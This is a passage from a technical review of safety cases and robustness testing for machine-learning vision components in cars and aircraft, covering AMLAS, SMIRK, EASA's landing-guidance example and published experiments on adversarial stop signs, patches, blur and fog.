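AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for machine-learning components, published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and builds the part of the safety case that covers the learned component. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK a year later.

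| Stage | What developers have to argue | In SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's safety requirements reflect its role in the system's hazards | Missed pedestrians and ghost braking, on a clear country road in daytime |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness capture what safety demands | Limits on misses and on clusters of misses, for upright pedestrians of varying pose, size and appearance |
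| 3. Data | The images are sufficient to represent those requirements | Simulated images with eight human figures, three of them used for training |
| 4. Model learning | The choice of model and training method is justified | An off-the-shelf YOLO network |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests show that the model meets the requirements | Tests that include figures the network has never seen |
| 6. Deployment | The claims still hold once the model is part of a working system | A monitor for unfamiliar images and some hand-written rules, in a simulator |

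A safety case for a vision component can most easily go wrong at the second stage, because everything later is measured against the requirements set there. SMIRK's requirements are better than they first appear. Besides the 7 percent limit on missed pedestrians, they allow more than one miss in at most 1 percent of five-image runs. If misses are independent and equally likely at all distances, a detector that missed 7 percent of pedestrians would miss more than once in about 4 percent of runs and fail the second requirement. To pass, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3 percent or lower.

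The limit on clustered misses would not be enough without the limit on the overall miss rate. A detector that missed exactly every fifth image would never miss twice in a run of five, but it would miss 20 percent of pedestrians.

For the third stage, Hodge and colleagues list completeness, robustness, accuracy and balance as the qualities the data need. SMIRK's data are accurate almost by definition, because the simulator sets each pedestrian's position. Completeness is much harder to argue, because the only pedestrians in the training set are three adults. The pedestrian figures held back for testing provide some evidence that the network generalises, but the same simulator generated them, so they can't show that the network would recognise a real child.

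If the model fails verification, the developers have to return to an earlier stage to collect more data or redefine the requirements. Redefining a requirement can be legitimate, for example if the original was stricter than braking required. It could also be a way of weakening the requirement to fit the model's results, so the safety case should record the old requirement and the reason for changing it.

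SMIRK's main claim is about safety, and some of the requirements under it are about robustness. Interpretability contributes less, because no claim depends on explaining why the network reported a particular pedestrian, although the open code and data let outsiders check the argument. Calling the component "trustworthy" instead of "safe" would not change any of the tests, and the team would have to explain which further properties it meant.

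The conclusion in the title, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, holds only for the simulated car in its narrow domain, so the paper's lasting value is probably as a complete, published worked example. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists later projects that apply similar methods to the software in Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts other road users' movements, and to small research vehicles that learn by trial and error. Other researchers have extended AMLAS to claims about reliability.

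### Monitors for unfamiliar images

The last stage of AMLAS must account for changes to a road or an airport after testing. Hodge and colleagues therefore argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will stay safe throughout its life. Part of this evidence comes from a monitor that checks whether the design assumptions still hold while the system is running.

An out-of-distribution detector, which monitors for unfamiliar inputs, can stop the system from acting on a suspicious image. It can also log the image so that engineers learn that an assumption has failed. Developers need to plan what the system does immediately after an alert, how they assess the alert's effect, and how they fix the cause.

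SMIRK's monitor does only part of the first job, because it checks only images in which the network has already reported a pedestrian. If someone's unfamiliar clothing causes the network to miss them, the monitor doesn't run. It therefore supports the claim about ghost braking but not the claim about missed pedestrians.

The monitor can even weaken that claim. Suppose the network misses 5 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the monitor wrongly rejects 3 percent of the network's correct detections. The component then misses 7.9 percent, which is over the limit, although the network alone would have met it. Testing the network without its monitor would not reveal these extra misses.

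Monitors can also miss some failures. Besides signs that are too rare in the training data, Hodge and colleagues describe inputs that the data cover but the model has failed to learn. This can happen when developers tune a traffic-sign detector for the best overall score and it fails to learn one of the signs. A monitor that compares new images with the training data would presumably treat that sign as familiar and raise no alarm, so developers need to find such gaps by testing before deployment.

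### A camera that guides a landing

EASA's worked example with the Swiss company Daedalean is closer to a real product than SMIRK, and Daedalean tested a prototype in flight. Their collaboration produced the idea of "learning assurance", which now underlies EASA's guidance. When EASA announced their first joint report, it highlighted a "W-shaped" process, which extends the usual V-shaped one with a second round of specifying and checking for data and training.

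The system helps pilots of small aircraft land on hard runways in daytime and good visibility. During the final descent, it uses images from a camera on the nose to calculate how far the aircraft is to the side of the correct path, or above or below it. Airports usually provide this information by radio. The neural network finds the runway in an image and works out its geometry. Conventional software and hardware perform the other 20 of the system's 22 listed functions, but the guidance is only as good as the network's two results.

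EASA puts the system at its lowest level of automation because the system informs the pilot but suggests no action. It can still contribute to failures rated up to "hazardous", the second most serious category. The example refers to two earlier reports for the list of hazards, but one obvious danger is guidance that looks valid and leads the aircraft to the ground short of the runway. Connecting the system to an autopilot could make the consequences worse.

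The hazard rating makes such a system harder to certify. Aviation normally requires assurance level B where a failure would be hazardous, but EASA does not yet allow that level for networks of this kind. An applicant would therefore have to justify a lower level for the network.

#### Robustness and explanations as objectives

The developers specified the conditions that matter, including altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. People marked the four corners of the runway in each image. When the developers split the images into training and test sets, they made sure the test set included some runways the network had not trained on. An independent group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase, so the developers could not tune the network to it.

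One of EASA's objectives is to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. As evidence, the example offers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, and an analysis of how the network's errors change the aircraft's calculated position.

Both are useful, but neither measures how well the network works in haze or with a low sun. A saliency map might reveal that the network relies on a building beside one runway, which would be a good reason to expect errors at other runways. Even if the map highlights only the runway, the network could still misplace a corner in poor light. The objective on adverse conditions therefore remains largely open. The treatment of security is also narrow, covering tampering with stored images and with training but not false markings on the ground.

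The explanation for the pilot is more convincing. The display shows an enlarged picture of the runway and marks where the network has placed its corners. By design, correctly placed corners imply accurate guidance, so a pilot can check the network's work at a glance without knowing anything about neural networks. The system also estimates its own uncertainty and disables its outputs when that estimate is high or the image is unfamiliar.

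Disabling the output is reasonable here because the pilot can still see the runway and land without help. In SMIRK, the same kind of monitor can cause the hazard, because discarding a detection means the car does not brake.

Interpretability matters more in this safety case than in SMIRK's because the pilot's check is a defence against bad guidance. The defence is limited because the pilot has only seconds to look at the display when near the ground, and a slightly misplaced corner may look correct on a small screen.

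#### What stayed open

EASA did not intend its examples to be complete, and this one has large gaps. The underlying reports do not explicitly set out all the requirements for the system and its parts, which would be central to a real assessment. For lack of time, the test flights used uncertified commercial hardware. Many of the checks on the final software are only descriptions of what the developers would do.

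The example's "trustworthiness analysis" covers the safety and security assessments that aviation already required, but not the ethics assessment that EASA's framework adds, so the new heading does not change the engineering.

### Certification in late 2026

Another Daedalean product, PilotEye, was supposed to be the first learned camera system to reach certification. It looks for nearby aircraft, birds and other hazards and alerts the pilot. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for approval by early 2025. By June 2025, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025), the expected date was the end of that year, and the American and European authorities had completed two of four audits. The company was aiming for assurance level C, one step below the levels that EASA rules out.

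*Daedalean PilotEye*, an article published that autumn by the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation and that Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, was to acquire Daedalean. No certification appears to have followed by December 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described a September conference at which EASA was still examining demonstrations, including software that helps crews weigh their options, and had yet to answer comments on its first proposed rules.

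The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised Aperture, which Universal Avionics advertises as combining cameras with machine learning, but this doesn't show that the FAA has approved a learned detector. Aperture's intended uses include obstacle detection and taxi guidance. According to AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture*, the initial version processes video from several cameras and displays it in the cockpit.

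Part of the delay is that regulators are still developing the certification process. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA report on work up to September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A conference paper, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), found that the American and European approaches still differed, which is a difficulty for a company that needs approval from both.

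Research has moved ahead of what regulators accept. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a learned system at level A, the most demanding assurance level. It uses "overarching properties", an alternative to the usual detailed checklists. The applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything extra it contains is harmless. The third argument is likely to be the hardest to make for a neural network, because nobody can list everything extra it has learned.

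### Robustness as a condition on each requirement

SMIRK and the landing camera both have some separate requirements or objectives for robustness. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues from the University of York and two other British universities propose instead that every performance requirement state the conditions under which it must hold. Robustness is then the range of those conditions.

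In one example, a car is 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing. The detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the conditions in a named row of a table. The first row describes a camera with no faults, and the third describes one with a lightly scratched lens. A reviewer can look up the third row and a tester can fit the lens it describes, but a claim that the detector is "robust" doesn't specify any conditions to check.

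To fill the table, engineers start with a list of 30 things that can degrade a car's camera and keep those that matter for the task. These fall into five groups: differences between individual cameras, ageing, wear and misuse, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car, such as distortion by the windscreen. Each factor has two or three possible states, such as absent, light or heavy for obstructions on the lens. Experts also note which factors tend to occur together, so that engineers can remove impossible combinations. This reduces the combinations in the wear and misuse group from 144 to 108.

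The five groups produce 252 rows. By the formula from Patel and Jung, showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes 299 independent observations without a miss, at an error probability of 5 percent. Doing so for every row would take about 75,000 observations, which is perhaps feasible, at least in a simulator. However, a real camera can be old, scratched and badly lit at once. Combining the five groups gives about 81 million rows, too many for any test programme to cover. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the problem of choosing the most critical rows to future work.

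Some of their other choices also need revisiting. They exclude faults that only slow the camera down or make it lose images, because these do not alter the images the network receives. But for a braking system that relies on several consecutive images, a lost image has the same effect as a missed pedestrian. They also treat malicious attacks as a single factor that is either present or absent. That may work for a row in a table, but it does not specify what the attacker can do, and a sticker on a jacket requires different tests from an altered video signal.

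The example requirement, that the detector "shall identify pedestrians", also has no number, and no detector can identify them every time. Engineers would need to add a permitted miss rate, derived from the hazard, and could then set a different rate for each condition depending on how often it occurs. The proposal would then solve a problem from the taxiing example, where a good average hid poor performance at dusk, because dusk would have its own row and its own limit.

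In this arrangement, robustness has a precise role in the safety argument. The argument doesn't involve interpretability or use the term "trustworthy".

### Cars that take instructions

SMIRK's network performs one task on an image, whereas a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions and produces both driving commands and an explanation in words. Yu and colleagues at York University in Canada developed safety-case patterns for such systems. These are reusable pieces of argument with gaps for the details of a particular system. They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator using only a camera.

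A passenger might tell one of these cars to reverse while somebody is standing behind it, a hazard that a pedestrian detector does not have. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote one pattern for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing, because whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation.

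The second pattern needed a change to the usual hazard analysis, which considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a sensible instruction. They did this partly because a car that refuses too many instructions collects penalty points in the simulator. A better reason to include the claim in a safety case is that a car is dangerous if it ignores a passenger who shouts "stop" because a child is in the road.

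The SimLingo safety case covers perception in much less detail than SMIRK's does. One of its goals is that SimLingo can "process information properly" from its camera. This covers everything that SMIRK's requirements specify, but it gives no distance, miss rate or list of conditions, so no test could show that it is false. A full safety case would need something like the SMIRK argument to support this goal. That argument would be difficult to write because the model goes from images to actions without necessarily outputting pedestrian detections.

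Yu and colleagues leave explainability, and robustness to ambiguous or hostile instructions, to later work. They mention that the explanations such cars give help passengers understand what the car is doing and feel safer, which is a claim about trust. An explanation might reassure passengers without describing what caused the car to act, and then it would not support a claim that the car is safe. Yu and colleagues use "trustworthy" to describe the systems they hope to encourage, while the top claim in their safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.

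### Arguing towards a known conclusion

People who write a safety case know from the start what it is supposed to conclude. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) warns that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people find more faults when they are looking for them.

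The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, since it had been flying for decades. The Nimrod had no learned components, but people could easily make the same assumption about a detector with an excellent test score.

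The bias can enter through a procedure, as in the method Yu and colleagues propose. For each lowest-level claim, their algorithm searches the system's documents for suitable evidence and attaches it, but it has no step to search for evidence against the claim. The method starts with a hazard analysis to look for failures, and analysts may repair weak spots in the patterns, but an engineer could follow the steps and complete the diagram without ever trying to refute any of it.

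For the landing example, EASA considers that the objectives for analysis, learning assurance and explainability "can be fully covered", so no extra protection against leftover risk is necessary. Since this is a teaching example, that may only mean that a future applicant could cover them. In an actual safety case, the conclusion would be premature, because the requirements are incomplete and robustness in bad conditions is untested.

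The main remedy is to write the doubts into the safety case. Engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a "defeater". In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, engineers search for defeaters and must either refute each one or acknowledge the remaining risk. A related method, eliminative argumentation, measures confidence by how many of the identified doubts the evidence has removed. For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the network has learned how the simulator draws people rather than what people look like. Photographs of real pedestrians could remove that doubt, but more images from the same simulator could not.

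This helps only if somebody thinks of the right doubts. Yu and colleagues cite several projects that use language models to suggest defeaters, including one that uses GPT-4 Turbo. A model gains nothing from the product's approval and can produce a long list with little human effort. But researchers also use language models to draft safety cases, and a model that missed a hazard when drafting the argument may well miss the same hazard when reviewing it.

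The older remedy is independent testing and review. AMLAS calls for testers who did not develop the model, and in the landing example the developers had no access to the test images. Lee and colleagues go further and propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether a safety case is complete and its evidence authentic. These outsiders need the authority to question the claims as well as the tests. A tester who only checked SMIRK against its requirements would use only upright pedestrians and would not learn how it responds to someone lying in the road.

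## Robustness experiments, from the model to the vehicle

A robustness claim in a safety case has to be based on measurements. Most published measurements are of the model alone, tested on a set of images. Fewer experiments connect the model to planning software, a simulated car or a real car and measure missed signs or collisions. Their results often conflict with the model's scores on images.

### Two measures of robustness

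One measure covers accidental changes such as noise, blur and fog. Testers apply K kinds of corruption to labelled images, each at S strengths, and average the model's accuracy over all of them:

Accuracy under corruption = (1 / KS) × Σ P(f(c(x)) = y), summed over all K × S corruptions c

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f is the model. ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark that later ones followed, uses 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image. As with the taxiing aircraft at dusk, a model can score well on average but fail completely in one condition, such as fog.

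The other measure asks about the worst change within a bound:

Accuracy under attack = P(f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε)

The altered image is x′, the double bars denote the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest size allowed. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists several ways to measure size, including the largest change to any single pixel value and the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

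Average and worst-case measures can give very different results. If a model recognises a stop sign in 999 of 1,000 slightly altered copies of a photograph, its average accuracy is 99.9 percent, but the photograph counts as a failure under the worst-case measure because the model missed one copy. The average is the better guide to performance in different weather, which varies independently of the model. An attacker will choose whichever alteration works, so the worst case is more useful for assessing attacks.

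Nobody can try every alteration within the bound. Researchers therefore search for a harmful one, and the accuracy they report is an upper limit that a better search may lower. Yan and Yin also describe a method that gives a guarantee, called randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

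R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model gives the top answer 99 percent of the time and the runner-up 1 percent. R is then about 1.16, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. Turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of size 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, or the larger change made by a sticker on a stop sign.

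### Detection scores and planned paths

Detectors need a different score from classifiers because they have to find objects as well as name them. The usual score is average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and counts a predicted box as correct only if it overlaps the real object closely enough. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) asked whether a fall in this score makes driving less safe in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*.

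The researchers used two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. For each of 600 recorded road scenes, planning software received the detected objects and looked for a path to a point 15 metres ahead, in the same lane or the next one on either side. The researchers counted a scene as safe if the software found a path and following it would not cause a collision.

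One attack changed every pixel by too little for people to notice. At the lower of two strengths, a single step of this attack cut DSGN's average precision on the easiest objects from 71 to 22 percent, and three steps cut it almost to zero. In another attack, a small printed patch in the camera's view made the detector report an object that wasn't there. The table shows the results for a car that stays in its lane, as percentages of all scenes.

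| Detector and attack | Average precision, easiest objects | No path found | Path with a collision | Safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 95.8 |
| DSGN, every pixel changed, three steps | Almost 0 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 95.8 |
| Stereo R-CNN, no attack | 56.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 95.3 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in a random place | 53.2 | 18.8 | 1.1 | 80.1 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the car's lane | 47.8 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 54.7 |

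DSGN lost nearly all its precision, yet the share of safe paths didn't change. Stereo R-CNN lost three points of precision to the randomly placed patch, and the share of safe paths fell by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by where the false objects appear. The attack on every pixel mostly produced false objects at the roadside, where they ruin precision but don't obstruct the car, whereas a false object in the lane blocks the path.

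They conclude that detection precision and driving safety are "decoupled", which is a little too strong. The loss of precision did make driving more dangerous, but far less than the precision scores would suggest. When the car using DSGN moved to the right-hand lane, the attack that brought precision almost to zero also raised the collision rate from 1.7 to 3.6 percent, or from about 9 scenes to 18. The strongest version of the attack raised it to 5.9 percent.

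A drop in the "safe path" column can also mean either that the planned path led to a collision or that the software found no path. Nearly all of the 15 points that Stereo R-CNN lost to the random patch came from scenes in which the software found no path, and the share of collisions hardly changed. A car without a path would presumably stop, which may be harmless or may be ghost braking in front of a lorry. The study can't show which, because each scene is a single moment.

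### Stop signs in closed-loop driving

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what its camera sees next, so a late detection can still lead to a successful stop. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, ran such tests with stop signs. They printed full-size signs with patterns from earlier research, filmed them at a real roadside from distances of 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often each of four detectors missed the sign at each distance. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The simulated car had a tracker, planning software from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

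On average, the altered signs went undetected about 45 percent of the time. The car nevertheless stopped in every run, ten at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 km/h, because the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 48 km/h the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90 percent of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

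The attack success rates also overstated the attacks' effect. The highest, 71 percent, was against YOLO v2, an old detector with a short range. YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign 66 percent of the time, averaged over the same distances. The pattern on the sign therefore accounted for about five of the 71 percentage points, and the detector's short range accounted for the rest.

The researchers next redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of trials. An attack's overall success rate at hiding the sign was again a poor predictor of violations. The original attack on YOLO v2 had a 71 percent success rate but caused no violations. A redesigned attack on the newer YOLO v5 hid the sign only 62 percent of the time, yet made the car run it in all ten trials at 56 km/h. That attack was most effective between 20 and 35 metres,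 just before the car had to brake.

The evidence that the earlier attacks were harmless is limited. By the formula from Patel and Jung, ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26 percent. The simulator also deleted detections at random and independently in each image, so a long run of misses was unlikely. If glare or an awkward angle hid a real sign in many consecutive images, the tracker would lose it more often. The same independence assumption made Pai's limit for a single image look so easy to meet.

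The result also depended on the settings of the tracker and the brakes. With other settings, one of the earlier attacks caused violations in 18 percent of runs on average. Even with the original settings, an earlier attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern, led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82 percent. Speed made a large difference. With YOLO v5, the original T-shirt caused no collisions in ten runs at 40 km/h and six in ten at 56 km/h. SMIRK's requirements don't cover this kind of clothing.

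### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs had fooled a production car in drive-by tests. Testing one car gives little evidence of how common the weakness is, so several of the researchers behind the stop-sign simulation tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), doesn't disclose which result belongs to which car, as agreed with the manufacturers.

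Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. The team prepared two versions of each of three published attacks and tested them against all five recognition functions, giving 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park in sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

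Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, and the rest never did. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original researchers transferred the same attacks between laboratory models. Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of one car, and the same methods never fooled that car's speed-limit function. Laboratory results also didn't predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful methods had transferred between laboratory models less than 20 percent of the time, while the method with the best laboratory record, 89.8 percent, failed on every car.

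A likely cause of the low success rate is that the cars store signs in memory. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

Memory makes a sign much harder to hide, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks with memory taken into account, and some that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time fell to 6.6 percent or less. But an attack that makes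 a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. With an independent 10 percent chance at each of ten moments, it succeeds at least once 65 percent of the time. A design that protects a car from missing a stop sign can therefore also make it remember one that doesn't exist, which could cause ghost braking in a car that acts on signs.

However, the explanation doesn't fit every car. The car that was fooled had a memory, and the only car without one was never fooled. Memory probably helped in some cases, but differences between the recognition models must also have mattered.

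The tests were also small and slow. Three failed attempts are compatible with an attack that works up to 63 percent of the time. A car has 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away at 8 km/h but only three at 56 km/h, so an attack that fails in a car park might work better on a road. The team measured what the display showed, which is closer to testing the whole system than measuring a model's output, but it doesn't test driving. A driver who sees the altered stop sign would most likely stop, whatever the display shows.

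### Driving models without a separate detector

Newer driving software often replaces the separate detector and tracker with an end-to-end model, which takes in sensor data and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands, or a path for a controller to follow. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulator. They disturbed only the camera images, with blur, coloured stripes or false objects.

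The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every offence. The factor is 0.5 for a collision with a pedestrian, 0.6 for a collision with a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Blurred images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in four | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

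Transfuser scored 36, the score that two collisions with vehicles would produce, even though ten of every 11 images in that run were clean. In the stop-sign tests, by contrast, the tracker filled the gaps in detection. An end-to-end model can in principle learn to do the same, but nobody has specified that it must. The undamaged sensors didn't prevent these failures either, so a second sensor is a safeguard only if the software has learned to rely on it when the camera fails.

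The other disturbances had irregular effects. Interfuser timed out on the undisturbed drive after 74 percent of the route, because it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily. Yet it scored a perfect 100 in three of its nine drives with striped images. The scores more likely vary a lot by chance than improve with interference, since they all come from a single route of 1,130 metres and apparently one drive for each setting. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ranking of the milder disturbances probably isn't reliable.

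The score has the same ambiguity as Zhang's safe paths. Under the most severe stripes, Transfuser scored 0.26 without any offences, because it covered only about three metres. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its commands. These restrictions also explain Interfuser's timeout on the clean drive. A carmaker might well prefer a car that is too slow to one that collides, but a single score doesn't distinguish between them.

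They also trained a network to recognise disturbed images, and it classified all 4,450 test examples correctly. The test used the same three kinds of disturbance as the training data, so the result doesn't show how the network would respond to kinds that weren't in its training data. They leave the car's response to an alarm to future work.

### Altered signs in glare and fog

Benchmarks usually test weather and attacks separately, although fog can also obscure a vandalised sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), tested the two together. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 48 km/h while five detectors processed the camera images. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores and required at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance at which it had to react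 to stop on a dry road. They ran 972 scenarios with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and then 1,056 more with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction.

In good conditions the detectors passed comfortably. With an altered sign in clear weather, the average confidence at the critical distance was 0.40, and adding a low sun directly ahead didn't change it. In thick fog with a low sun but no staged glare (the sun was apparently to one side or behind), it was 0.02, and confidence didn't reach 0.75 until the car was 11 or 12 metres away. At that speed a car travels more than 13 metres during a one-second reaction, so it would pass the sign before it began to brake.

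The detailed cases don't include an unaltered sign in the same fog, so they can't show whether alteration and fog reinforce each other. Fog alone may have caused most of the loss. The earlier scenarios support this, since fog and low sun had the largest effects of all the weather conditions. Results this bad can also occur without an attacker. In clear weather, an ambulance parked partly in front of an ordinary sign reduced the average confidence at the critical distance to practically zero.

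The researchers also drove a real car past a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 16 km/h, the average confidence was high from 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered just before the car had to brake. A tracker or a sign memory could probably have bridged that gap. At 40 km/h, confidence was zero at the critical distance of 19 metres, and memory could not have helped because no detector had found the sign yet.

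In the faster run, all five detectors reported no sign, so comparing their outputs, as Salay and colleagues proposed for separately trained recognisers, would have raised no alarm. The five had different designs but were all trained on the same public collection of photographs. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat low confidence combined with close agreement as an indication of systemic failure. However, a car on the road can't distinguish this failure from an empty roadside, where the detectors should also agree that no sign is present.

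The study measured perception only, and its fog is a simplified version of real fog. The detectors had no special training for driving, so a carmaker's own detectors would probably do better. The 0.75 threshold was chosen for this experiment, and a lower one would turn some of the failures into passes, although no sensible threshold would count 0.02 as a detection.

### Consistency in general models

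A good average can also hide occasional failures outside driving. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general AI models, which can answer questions about text and images, on 544 tasks that people find easy. In one task, models must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam. The tasks come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the tasks correctly on a single try. When the Google researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 86 percent, and individual models' scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

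Much of the drop from 97 to 86 percent comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right 89 percent of the time. Consistency is stricter than average-case robustness, because one mistake makes the whole family count as wrong, but milder than worst-case robustness, because nobody searches for the most harmful variant.

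The five models also succeeded at least once in every family, which suggests that their mistakes are scattered. Repeated attempts can correct scattered mistakes, as in Pai's rule of six detections in 12 images.

These results matter for vision because they show where current general models are least dependable, and because developers build vision-language-action models such as SimLingo on general models that read images, though usually much smaller ones. They don't provide an error rate for any driving system, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which failure would be surprising, not a sample of what a camera sees on a road. The models also answered questions about still images rather than a continuous stream, had no time limit and didn't control a vehicle. A car might tolerate an isolated mistake that lasts for one image, but a model that takes several seconds to answer would be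 useless for emergency braking even if it were always correct.

### What a component test can establish

A component test can show that a system is unsafe if the vehicle has no other source for the information the component provides. In the NIST run at 40 km/h, a car with only those five detectors and no map couldn't have stopped comfortably at the sign, whatever its planner did. A car that already had the sign in its map might have stopped anyway. Somebody therefore has to check the rest of the car before concluding from a bad detector that the car is dangerous.

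When a fragile model is part of a safe system, the cause of its fragility matters. Fog doesn't adapt to a car's tracker, so engineers who have shown that the tracker bridges gaps in detection can expect it to keep doing so in similar fog. An attacker, however, can study the whole system. The simulated car stopped reliably until Wang and his colleagues designed their signs around its braking distance. A safety case should therefore give little credit to protection against attacks that wasn't designed for that purpose.

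It is even harder to infer safety from a good detector. Zhang and his colleagues gave their planner the true position of every object, which amounts to perfect detection. The planner then found a safe path in 98 percent of scenes when the car stayed in its lane, and in 85 percent when it moved to the right. With DSGN the figures were 96 and 83 percent, so perfect detection added only about two percentage points. Some of the remaining scenes may have had no free lane on the right. In the others, the planner failed despite having the correct object positions. These results give quantitative support to Dobbe's argument that reliable components don't make a safe system, though only for one simple planner.

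In the stop-sign simulation, the outcome also depended on how hard the car braked. With a tracker that drops a sign after five missed images, one attack made the car run the stop sign in half of the trials at 56 km/h when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second squared, it stopped every time. The detector and the altered sign were the same in both cases. Gentle braking has to begin about 36 metres from the line and hard braking about 20 metres, and the detector missed the sign much more often at the longer distance.

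Component tests are more useful when they count the errors that the vehicle can't compensate for. Redesigning the stop-sign attacks raised violations from none to about 70 percent of runs, but the attacks' average success rate over all distances rose only from 55 to 73 percent. Within the distances critical for braking, the success rate rose more sharply, from 31 to 69 percent. An equivalent test for Zhang's planner would count false objects in the car's lane and ignore those at the roadside. Salay's hazardous patterns and Ceccarelli and Montecchi's weighted scores apply the same principle.

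Such a score is valid only for a particular vehicle and speed. If a supplier sells the same detector to two carmakers whose vehicles differ in braking strength and in how long they keep a detected sign in memory, it would need separate critical distances for each and would have to recalculate them after any update to the tracker.

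## Experiments on explanations and on combining properties

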